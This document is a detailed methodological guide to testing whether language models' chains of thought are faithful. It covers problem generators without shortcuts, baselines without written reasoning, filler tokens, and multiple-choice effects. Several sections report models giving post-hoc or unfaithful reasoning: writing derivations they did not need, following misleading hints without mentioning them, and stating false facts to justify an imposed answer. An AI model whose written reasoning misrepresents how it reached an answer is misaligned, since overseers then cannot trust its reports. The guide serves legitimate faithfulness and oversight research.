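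State tracking puts the same structure into a story. For example, the prompt lists where the red door and the blue door of each room in a building lead, and the model has to work out where someone ends up after going through a given sequence of doors. Each event's effect has to depend on the current state. If Anna puts the coin in the drawer, the model can tell where the coin is without knowing what happened to it earlier.

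Using larger numbers in arithmetic problems makes each step harder but doesn't necessarily add steps that depend on one another. Multiplication, division and adding up a long list of numbers are all in TC0, so the theorems don't imply that a model must write anything down to do them. In practice, larger numbers do make direct answers worse, as GPT-4o's scores on GSM8K-Hard show. But they also lowered its accuracy with a chain of thought, which leaves fewer correct answers to test. A longer calculation with two- or three-digit numbers is probably a better choice.

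Adding steps often makes the prompt longer, and a model might fail because of the length alone. Control problems can test for this. They have equally long lists, but an instruction near the end sets the state outright, for example by putting the letters back in the order ABCDE, so only the last few steps matter. If the model can answer the controls directly but not the real problems, prompt length isn't the reason it fails.

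### A 100-step problem with a shortcut

Suppose the tester uses the rule x → (5x + 2) mod 11, where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11, and starts from 3:

- 5 × 3 + 2 = 17, which leaves 6
- 5 × 6 + 2 = 32, which leaves 10
- 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, which leaves 8
- 5 × 8 + 2 = 42, which leaves 9
- 5 × 9 + 2 = 47, which leaves 3

The sequence returns to 3 after five steps and then repeats. Since 100 is a multiple of 5, the answer after 100 steps is 3. After 103 steps it is 8, the same as after three steps. A solution that follows the instructions has 100 steps, but the model needs at most the five steps of the cycle and a remainder.

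Choosing another starting number doesn't help. The numbers 0, 2, 1, 7 and 4 form a second cycle of five, and 5 stays at 5. A rule with 11 possible values has to return to an earlier one within 11 steps.

A larger modulus makes the cycles longer but leaves another shortcut. Applying the rule twice is the same as applying x → (3x + 1) mod 11 once, and applying it four times is the same as applying x → (9x + 4) mod 11 once. Six doublings give the rule for 64 steps, and combining the rules for 64, 32 and 4 steps gives the rule for 100. This works for any modulus, because two "multiply and add" rules always combine into another rule of the same form.

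Ordinary arithmetic problems can be shortened in the same way. The six-step calculation that takes 17 to 1,141 (multiply by 6, subtract 35, multiply by 4, add 58, halve, multiply by 7) simplifies to 84x − 287. If a test set keeps the six operations and changes only the starting number, a model can replace all six steps with one multiplication and one subtraction.

Using a different, randomly chosen operation at each step, and drawing new ones for every problem, leaves no cycle to spot and no single formula to reuse. A model could still, in principle, combine neighbouring steps in pairs, all in parallel, then combine the results the same way, and get through 100 steps in seven rounds. The small transformers that tracked more steps than they had layers must have been doing several steps at once somehow. The number of steps in a problem is therefore never proof that the model needs to write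 them out.

### Other shortcuts and how to check for them

Most shortcuts show up if the tester runs some checks on the generator before involving the model at all.

| Shortcut | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | A published puzzle, or a well-known value such as 10! | Change the names and numbers. If direct accuracy drops sharply, the model had probably seen the original. |
| Closed form | Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, when 100 × 101 / 2 gives 5,050 | Have a program look for repeated states, and ask a strong model with plenty of time to reason to find a formula. Be suspicious if direct accuracy stays level as the steps increase. |
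| Skewed answers | The rule x → (4x + 3) mod 8 gives 7 from the second step on, whatever the start | Count the correct answers across the set, and score a guesser that always gives the most common one. |
| Order that makes no difference | Turning a dial by a list of amounts, where only the total counts | Shuffle the steps and recompute. The correct answer should usually change. |
| Early steps that don't matter | Anna's coin in the drawer | Change the starting state or the first step and recompute. Discard the problem if the answer stays the same. |
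| Partial knowledge | Five letters have 120 orders, but an even number of swaps can reach only 60 of them | Work out the chance level from the answers that remain possible. |

A model that can work out only part of an answer and guesses the rest can score as if it sometimes reasoned through the whole problem. One of the tasks that He and colleagues gave their small transformers also had 60 possible answers, but counting alone narrows these to four. On lists of 128 steps, the models that wrote no reasoning got a quarter right, exactly the score expected from counting correctly and guessing among those four. Someone who took 1 in 60 as the chance level would have wrongly concluded that the models could often follow all 128 steps.

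Counting answers across the whole problem set doesn't always reveal skew, because the answers may be evenly spread overall and still be easy to predict from the last instruction or the starting value. A tester can group the problems by each of these features and check whether one answer dominates within a group.

### How many steps to use

The model must be able to solve the problem when it writes out its reasoning, so adding steps doesn't always help. In He and colleagues' rotation test, Qwen3-32B with its full chain of thought got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Beyond eight, none of the Qwen3 models got more than 7.5%. Accuracy without written reasoning was already close to chance at four rotations, so adding rotations only reduced the number of correct answers to study.

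It makes sense to start with two or three steps, add one at a time, and stop soon after the model's accuracy without written reasoning falls to chance. Each step should be easy, such as swapping two letters or adding small numbers. Looking up one of 60 orientations in a long table is easy to get wrong, and a model that makes such mistakes will get long problems wrong however faithfully it writes out its reasoning.

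## Measuring what the model can do without written reasoning

Whether the items come from a benchmark or a generator, the tester still has to find out which of them the model can answer directly. The procedure is:

1. Force the model to answer each item directly.
2. Check that the outputs contain no working.
3. Repeat this enough times to estimate a success rate for each item.
4. Run the same items with full written reasoning.
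5. Keep the items that the model solves reliably with reasoning and not without it.

The no-reasoning baseline is the model's accuracy when it answers directly. The hardest part is getting answers that really are direct, because most current models reason by default and some don't let users turn this off.

### Forcing a direct answer

It helps to combine several methods of preventing written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 and other models do mathematics without a CoT. The prompt told the model to answer immediately with just the number, and included ten solved examples, each answered with a bare number. Greenblatt also prefilled Claude's reply, writing its first word, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue from there.

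| Method | What the tester does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model to give only the answer | The model writes working anyway, especially on harder items |
| Prefilled answer stem | Starts the reply with "Answer:" | Many newer models reject prefilling. The model may also answer, keep reasoning and correct itself, so only the first answer should count |
| Output constraint | Sets a short length limit, or a format with room only for the answer | A model that starts with working runs out of room and scores zero |
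| Thinking mode off | Changes a setting | The model writes its steps in the visible reply, or the setting doesn't exist |

A model told not to reason in writing can often do so anyway. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a count and then answer an arithmetic problem without reasoning. About 61% of the outputs still contained reasoning. After they discarded those outputs, the model's accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When they prefilled the count and the answer stem, almost no outputs contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57.0%. The model had mostly written out its working on harder problems, so discarding those outputs left an easier set.

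From the first run alone, a tester could tell only that Opus 4.5's direct accuracy was between 26% (if it would have got every discarded problem wrong) and 87% (if it would have got them all right). The problem was worse for Claude Opus 4.6, which doesn't allow prefilling. About 90% of its outputs contained reasoning, so its score of roughly 91% came from only the remaining 10% or so.

When the model doesn't answer directly, a tester can repeat the question until every item has the same number of direct answers, instead of discarding the output. If the model almost never answers an item directly, it is best to record that item as unmeasured.

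### Checking for working

Turning off a model's thinking mode usually stops only the separate block of reasoning before the reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested three Qwen3 models that have a thinking switch. Another model judged the replies written with thinking off and found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% with thinking on and 82.9% with it off, but the "off" replies averaged 958 tokens. A tester who used 82.9% as the score without written reasoning would underestimate the gain from reasoning, at about 10 points, and might reject a suitable dataset.

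The model may write some of this working only because the prompt asks for it, since the example prompt in Wang and colleagues' paper tells the model to reason step by step. They also compare Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Because the older model never wrote words such as "wait" or "hmm", they say it answers without reasoning. But its replies on MATH500 averaged 703 tokens, so it must have been writing out solutions too. Searching for hesitation words is therefore a poor check for written reasoning. Reply length is a better one, because a direct answer to a calculation should be only a few tokens long.

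*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the no-thinking mode of released models as a softened form of thinking. With an open-weight model, the tester can also prefill an empty thinking block, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did for Kimi K2.5 in *Reading Between the Dots*. An answer stem should follow the empty block, because *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models can start reasoning again even after the prefix "Okay, I have finished thinking."

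Some models also hide their reasoning, so a tester may wrongly conclude that they answered without any. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that newer Claude models leave out the text of their thinking by default, although Anthropic still charges for it. The tester should therefore compare the number of output tokens billed with the length of the visible reply. If a reply of "42" is billed as 800 tokens, the model reasoned before answering.

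The tester also needs to check that the model reasons in the condition with reasoning. Newer Claude models determine when to think and may skip it on a question that seems simple. If this happens on many items, the tester is partly comparing direct answers with direct answers.

### Models that always reason

According to Anthropic, users can't turn off thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. They can turn it off on Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort settings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a similar option under another name. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Fable 5.1 rejects prefilled replies, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Haiku 5.5 can reject them too. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese version of its guide to thinking, says that thinking can't be turned off on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash has a "minimal" setting, but the model may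 still think when it is used.

One workaround is to force a tool call, which requires the model to reply with a structured request to another program. If a Claude model accepts a forced call, its reply starts with the call and contains no thinking. A tester could define a tool whose only input is a number and have the model enter its answer there. Fable 5 accepts forced tool calls even though its thinking is always on, but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't.

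When thinking is off, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes its internal thinking tags into the visible reply. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that telling the model not to think makes this more likely.

If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, the tester can run it at its lowest effort setting and record how many tokens it uses. If the model repeatedly gets an item wrong after a little reasoning, it probably can't solve that item without any, but if it gets the item right, it may or may not have needed the reasoning. The tester can also exclude items that an older model in the same family answered without reasoning, since the newer model can probably do the same. However, an older model's failure to answer an item directly doesn't show that the newer model needs to reason about it.

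Many outside testers would find it simpler to use an open-weight model. Anthropic provides only a summary of Claude's thinking, never the raw text, so an outsider couldn't run a perturbation test on that text even with a perfect baseline.

### When the direct score is too low

A model may also fail because it doesn't understand how it is supposed to answer. This lowers the baseline and makes written reasoning look more necessary than it is.

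In an extreme case, Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, asked to multiply four-digit numbers without written reasoning, got 0% right with no examples in the prompt and 90.6% with ten. The examples can't have taught it long multiplication, so they must have shown it how to answer. The way a model is run also affects its score. The same model scored 99.3% on the multiplication through a commercial service, and on multi-step arithmetic it scored 0.9% when run locally and 18.9% through the service.

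The same problem probably affects some of the results that Basu and Chakraborty present as genuine reasoning. MiniMax-M2.5 labelled reviews as positive or negative with 89.7% accuracy, 69 points better than without a CoT, so its direct accuracy was about 21% on a task where guessing gets 50%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 67% at sorting news into four topics, a gain of 52 points, which implies a direct score of 15% where guessing gets 25%. In both cases, removing single sentences from the CoT changed the answer more than a third of the time, so the models may well have used their reasoning, but the gains don't show that they needed it.

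A score below chance is a clear sign that something is wrong with the test. Faults that leave the score above chance are harder to spot, so it helps to include some very easy questions in the same format, such as 7 + 5. If the model gets those wrong, the format needs fixing. The tester should also read a sample of the wrong answers to see whether the model refused, was cut off, or gave the right number in a form that the scoring program marked wrong.

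### Filler text before the answer

A CoT gives the model both written reasoning and extra computation, since each added token is another position at which the network can process the question. Requiring a direct answer removes both, so a failure doesn't show which one the model needed.

To check whether extra tokens help even when they contain no reasoning, the tester puts meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that filler didn't help, but it does help many newer models. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, and adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised its accuracy without written reasoning from 45% to 51%. Showing the problem five times instead of once had the same effect. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the model scored 90.6%.

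The reasoning gain is therefore about 45 points with the ordinary baseline and 40 with filler. The difference is roughly 53 problems that seem to need written reasoning but that the model can solve after reading a list of numbers. Because the model doesn't need the content of written steps to solve these problems, a faithfulness test should exclude them by including a filler condition in the baseline.

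One reader suggested that the filler might work as a hint that the tester expected a correct answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. When given the filler without an explanation, it scored 50.4%.

These are some of the results on harder arithmetic, with five to seven operations per problem. The filler was counting to 100, and the repeat condition showed the problem ten times:

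| Model | Ordinary direct answer | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, but repeating the problem raised it by 15 points, so a tester who tried only filler would have wrongly concluded that extra tokens hurt the model. The type of filler can matter just as much. Baherwani and colleagues found that a list of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points from filler on multiple-choice questions, but large losses on most models from long runs of padding tokens.

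It therefore makes sense to try counting, dots and repeats, at two or three lengths each, and to drop an item if the model solves it in any condition. The filler has to come after the question, because Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication with filler there, compared with 1.6 points when it came before.

Filler also helps on tasks other than arithmetic. Redwood Research reports large gains on questions that chain several facts together. Brauer and colleagues cite one of its results, a rise from 18% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro on questions with three linked facts. In their own tests on systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested repeating the prompt on several popular models and found improvements in 47 of 70 comparisons and declines in none, though Greenblatt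 notes that those models could still write steps in their replies.

Researchers disagree about why filler works. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results, such as the two numbers in a sum, from the model's internal activations at the filler positions. When they swapped those activations between two questions, the answer often moved towards that of the other question. But Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication when they blocked the filler positions from using the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions. The explanation matters little for choosing items, since the filler has no useful content either way.

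### Working out the reasoning gain

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions with four options each. It gets 164 right with written reasoning (82%) and 62 right with direct answers (31%), so the reasoning gain is 51 points. The standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.043

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of about ±8 points.

Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. If the model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random, the share it knows is (score − 25%) / 75%. This gives 76% with reasoning and 8% without. By this estimate, the model knew about 16 of the answers without reasoning and guessed another 46 correctly. It may not have known any, because the margin on the 31% score is ±6 points, so the range just reaches the 25% expected from guessing alone.

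This correction is rough. A model that can rule out one of four options will guess right a third of the time, and one that favours option B will do well if B is often correct.

The two conditions should use the same questions so that the tester can compare them item by item. If the model also solves with reasoning everything that it knows directly, the expected results are:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
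|---|---|---|
| **Right with reasoning** | 53 | 111 |
| **Wrong with reasoning** | 9 | 27 |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two conditions disagree. Here those items split 111 to 9, and dividing the difference by the square root of the total gives 102 / √120 ≈ 9.3. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. For Qwen3-32B on the hardest HiToM stories, the split was 49 to 39, which gives only 1.1, so Gong and colleagues' result is compatible with thinking making no difference overall.

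Pairing the items can make a test much more sensitive. Of the 907 competition problems, Opus 4.5 mostly solved the same ones with and without filler, so Greenblatt's paired test gave a p-value of about 0.0000004 for the effect of filler. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems would give about 0.01.

The effect of filler is also worth checking item by item. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score only slightly when the model had to add two facts, such as two atomic numbers, yet Brauer and colleagues found that 135 of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right when the filler consisted of counting.

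### Deciding which items to keep

One try per condition is enough to estimate the average gain from reasoning, but not to identify which items need it. In the example, the model got 111 items right with reasoning and wrong without it. Under the same assumptions, about 9 of those were lucky guesses in the reasoning condition. Selecting only those 111 would also miss another 34 items that do need reasoning, because the model guessed them right without it.

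On free-response questions, where lucky guesses are rare, the tester can ask each question several times without allowing written reasoning and keep it if the model never answers correctly. Ten tries can be too few, because a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time without reasoning still has about an 11% chance of getting no correct answers in ten tries (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). It takes 21 tries to bring this chance below 1%. Thirty tries without a correct answer are good evidence that the true rate is below about 10%. Direct answers are short, so the extra tries take little compute compared with the reasoning condition.

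The same rule doesn't work for multiple choice. A model that guesses among four options has only a 5.6% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so requiring ten wrong answers would reject about 94% of the items it can't solve. In the example, the rule would keep about 8 of the 136 items that need reasoning.

A looser rule, such as at most five right in ten tries, keeps 98% of the items on which the model is guessing, but also 62% of those it can solve directly half the time. Allowing at most 15 right in 40 tries keeps 97% and 8%, respectively. Free-response questions need far fewer tries to filter items about as well.

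The tester also has to decide what counts as reliably solving an item with reasoning. If the tester keeps items that the model answers correctly in at least nine of ten attempts, an item with a true success rate of 95% has about a 91% chance of being kept, and an item with a true success rate of 80% has about a 38% chance.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent. If the model runs at temperature zero, the setting that removes nearly all randomness from its choice of words, ten tries will mostly give the same answer. Baherwani and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Some newer models, including Haiku 5.5, can reject a custom temperature. With those models, the tester can use the default and change the solved examples between tries.

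However strict the rule, some items will pass by chance. Suppose a model answering directly solves half the items in a pool 20% of the time and the other half never, and an item passes only if the model fails it on all ten direct tries. About a tenth of the items that pass will be ones the model can sometimes solve. The direct score on the passing items from those ten tries will still be 0%, because any item with a correct answer was removed. The tester should therefore collect new direct answers on the final set and report that score instead.

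### Repeating the baseline for each model

Researchers can't reuse a filtered set on another model without measuring the baseline again. Models are also quickly getting better at answering without written reasoning. In a follow-up essay carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5, without reasoning, correctly solves half of the problems that take a typical contestant in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 3.5 minutes. This figure had been doubling every nine months. If the trend continues, the best models will reach about nine minutes by December 2026. These times are approximate because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need.

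A single new model release can make a problem set useless. Baherwani and colleagues found that on arithmetic with five to seven operations, GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% when asked to answer directly. The jump is suspiciously large, and since neither model allows prefilling, GPT-5.5 may have used hidden reasoning. The number of tokens billed per answer would help show whether it did. If it didn't, hardly any of the problems that were suitable for testing GPT-5.2 would work for GPT-5.5.

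Published problems can also become unreliable tests because models memorise them. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, solved 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets, including MATH and past AIME papers, and did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on the hard problems. Greenblatt keeps the 907-problem set private to prevent memorisation. Testers can also avoid it by using a generator to make new problems for each test.

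Old baselines can also become impossible to check. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for removal from its API on November 30, 2026, about 14 months after the date in the model's version name. After that, checking a published baseline for the model will depend on whether the researchers saved the raw outputs.

A report of a faithfulness test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the baseline:

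- the exact model version, the service or software that ran it, and the date
- the full prompt, including any solved examples, and the method of forcing direct answers
- how many outputs contained working, how the tester detected it, and what happened to those outputs
- the number of tries per item, the temperature, and the rule for keeping items
- both scores with their margins and the chance level, and the four counts from the item-by-item comparison
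- the results with each kind of filler and with repeats
- how many items passed, and the direct score on the fresh batch

The number of items that passed limits what the test can detect. If only 8 of 200 passed, a model that ignores its written reasoning a quarter of the time still has a 10% chance of showing no sign of it.

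## Why multiple-choice questions let a model answer first and reason afterwards

Many well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, are multiple choice. This format makes lucky guesses more common, and the options also contain information that can help the model pick the right answer without doing the work the question seems to call for. The model may then write out that work anyway to justify an answer it already has.

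### Other ways to reach the right letter

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) uses an MMLU question about the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The options are (A) 2500, (B) 2, (C) 50 and (D) 25.

The standard solution calls the width w. Then w² + (2w)² = 125, so w is 5, the length is 10 and the area is 50. But a model could arrive at C in several other ways:

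| Method | On this question |
|---|---|
| Guessing | One guess in four is right. |
| Elimination | The diagonal is about 11.2 and both sides must be shorter than that, so the area is below 125 and 2500 is impossible. |
| Cues in the options | 2500 is 50 squared and 25 is half of 50. Wrong options are often distortions of the right one, which makes 50 look like the original. |
| Working backwards | An area of 50 would mean sides of 5 and 10, and 5² + 10² = 125, which matches the diagonal. |
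| Picking the nearest option | A model that makes a slip and gets 48 will still choose 50. |

A model can use any of these methods without mentioning it. For example, it could choose C by ruling out 2500 and favouring 50 among the rest. It could then write "let the width be w" and derive 50 correctly, though it hadn't needed the derivation to choose. Working backwards takes some calculation, but often little enough that the model doesn't need to write it down.

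Picking the nearest option causes a different problem. Suppose the model does rely on its written steps, and an experimenter changes "w = 5" to "w = 4.9". The area is now 48.02, which isn't an option, so the model picks 50. The letter stays the same, so the perturbation test counts the model as ignoring its reasoning even though it used the altered line. If the model had to write the number, its answer would change.

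### What models gain from seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K and MATH. Where they could, they gave the same questions both as multiple choice and as free response, where the model has to produce the answer itself. They presented the questions in five ways:

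| What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the question | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question and options | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question only | Reasons, then gives its own answer |
| Question first, options later | Reasons about the question, then picks an option |
| Options with one replaced by "No other option is correct" | Reasons and picks an option, as in the other multiple-choice versions |

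Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave free responses. The gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size isn't public, must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% on free response and could gain less than 23 points. When models could reason only before the options appeared, their multiple-choice scores still predicted their free-response scores well.

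Some of the gap is just guessing. Raman and colleagues subtract that part and call the rest exploitation. For questions with k options,

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is the accuracy when the model sees the options before reasoning and A_FT is the free-response accuracy. For a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them,

(0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20

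The raw gap here is 30 points. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the other 40% would get a quarter of its guesses right, which accounts for 10 points. Guessing does not explain the other 20 points.

Models sometimes get a question right only when they see the options, partly because they pick the option closest to their free-response answer. Reasoning models did this in about 23% of such cases. Some models that weren't trained to reason did it much more often, including Gemma 3 12B, at 86%.

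The three reasoning models with the highest exploitation scores all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so the ranking mostly reflects how much worse each one did without them. Small models are therefore not necessarily better at using the options.

Strict grading probably also widened the gap. A program compared free-response answers with the answer key as numbers or formulas. The published code marks 3.3333 wrong if the key has 3.33, but a model that sees 3.33 among the options will pick it.

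Other comparisons have found smaller or less consistent effects. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six chatbots answered 86.9% of news questions correctly when given five options and about 70% to 71% without options. Exploitation is about 10 points by Raman and colleagues' formula. The format didn't change which chatbots did best.

In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models diagnosed six medical cases in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of these passes were in free response and six were in multiple choice, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven models passed without options but only one passed with them. So options sometimes make a question harder, perhaps because a wrong one looks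 convincing.

A gap in accuracy between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats shows that the model could answer many of the questions only with help from the options. If the CoT for one of those questions gives a full derivation, that derivation can't be the whole explanation of the answer. The written reasoning may still be faithful in other cases. A model that writes "2500 is too large, and 2 is too small" before choosing between the other two options may be describing exactly what it did.

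### Answering without the question

Experiments that leave out the question provide the clearest evidence that options give away answers. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions about how a passage continues, and had them answer directly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points.

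Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag this way. People wrote the correct options in that dataset and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the correct answers.

To test whether the models had memorised the answers, Balepur and colleagues gave them each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer in all four places, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rose slightly above the baseline in just one case. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did worse when they had to judge each option separately, which suggests that they were comparing the options with one another.

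The models could sometimes work out the missing question. The researchers had Llama 2 guess the question and then answer its own guess. In 43 ARC cases, Llama 2 gave the right answer and one of the options could answer the question it had guessed. In 42% of those cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

These were older models answering without reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment on 12 newer models, with and without written reasoning. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small amount. GPT-4.1 scored 49.1% on ARC with direct answers and 51.8% with reasoning. So the models could get most of their options-only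 accuracy without written reasoning.

When the models reasoned, they often described how they chose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote when shown only the answer options. They found that the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated bad ones, looked for patterns and guessed the missing question. Some of the reasoning used superficial cues, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly.

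The researchers argue that inferring a missing question is a real skill, so a good score from the options alone doesn't always mean that the dataset is flawed. This matters for judging the model's ability, but less for testing faithfulness. If the model can choose an answer without working through the problem in writing, the question is a poor choice for a faithfulness test, even if the model's method is clever.

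They also ran three checks on whether the reasoning was faithful:

- The models usually kept the same answer when they added reasoning. This is weak evidence, since post-hoc reasoning would leave the answer unchanged too.
- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. This shows that the text and the answer agree, which they also would if the model had chosen first.
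- The researchers planted oddities in 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing it with "banana". The three models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

The third check is the most informative, but the oddities were hard to miss. The prompt also left out the question and allowed "any strategy necessary", so the models couldn't write a proper solution instead of the shortcut, which they can do in an ordinary test.

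When the researchers put the questions back, the models still eliminated options and used some superficial cues in their written reasoning. The cues usually appeared as a final check, after the model had solved the problem. In a question about a turtle, for instance, a model noted that some of the speeds were implausibly fast. But the order of the text doesn't show when the model first used the cue. It may have ruled out those speeds as soon as it saw them.

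The result of a test also depends on whether the tester reads the model's thinking or only its visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. When a model followed the hint, keywords related to the hint appeared in its thinking but not in its visible answer 55.4% of the time.

### When the model settles on its answer

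Probing a model's internal activations, or forcing it to answer partway through its reasoning, can show more directly whether it chose its answer early. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, a probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% before the first reasoning step and never fell below that level.

One of these questions was about the term "New World Order". The probe strongly favoured option B as soon as the model had read the prompt. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

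High probe confidence doesn't always mean the model has settled on an answer, though. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. Once the model worked out that B was right only for Python 2, both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

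Both datasets in that study have four options per question, so the format can't explain why answers to recall questions were readable so much earlier than answers to graduate-level science questions. A multiple-choice question can therefore still require reasoning if it is hard enough for the model and the options don't reveal too much about the answer.

The pattern is similar with two options. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five small models from just before the models started to reason. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

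The 0.88 came from Gemma 2 9B, which also gained more from reasoning on that task than any other model, going from 65.4% to 89.6%. So a model's answer can be fairly predictable even when reasoning improves its accuracy a lot. Perhaps the probe detected features of the problem that tend to go with one answer, rather than a decision the model had already made.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the answer, and the model sometimes stated false facts to support the new one. When asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible, for example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This shows that a model can write a justification for an answer imposed from outside. But because the researchers kept pushing throughout the response, the experiment doesn't show how much the model's initial leaning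 matters when nobody interferes.

Models can also decide early on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of free-response mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They excluded responses where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They cut the remaining responses' reasoning after each sentence and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence in its answer. On average, the jump came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end.

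When they altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning up to that point, the model gave the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after that point. So even on problems where the model needs to reason, much of the later text may only check or repeat an answer it already has.

Boppana and colleagues stress task difficulty, but Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more. Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The findings are compatible, because Scalena and colleagues had removed the easy items that a model can answer from the start.

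In written arithmetic, the answer may settle even later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only once the model gives it correctly and makes no later mistakes. By that standard, answers settled near the end of the reasoning. The models could often give the right answer before reasoning, but then got it wrong when interrupted partway through.

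*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) recommends a similar definition, since a probe can detect information about an answer before the model would give that answer. An answer that stays the same when the model is forced to respond at several points is therefore better evidence of an early decision than a single probe reading.

### Subject and format

Raman and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Sprague and colleagues, who concluded that the answer format makes little difference to where written reasoning helps. Sprague and colleagues looked at two datasets without answer options. Reasoning didn't help on average on MuSiQue, and planning the answer first helped only a little on BiGGen Bench, where a second model grades longer answers.

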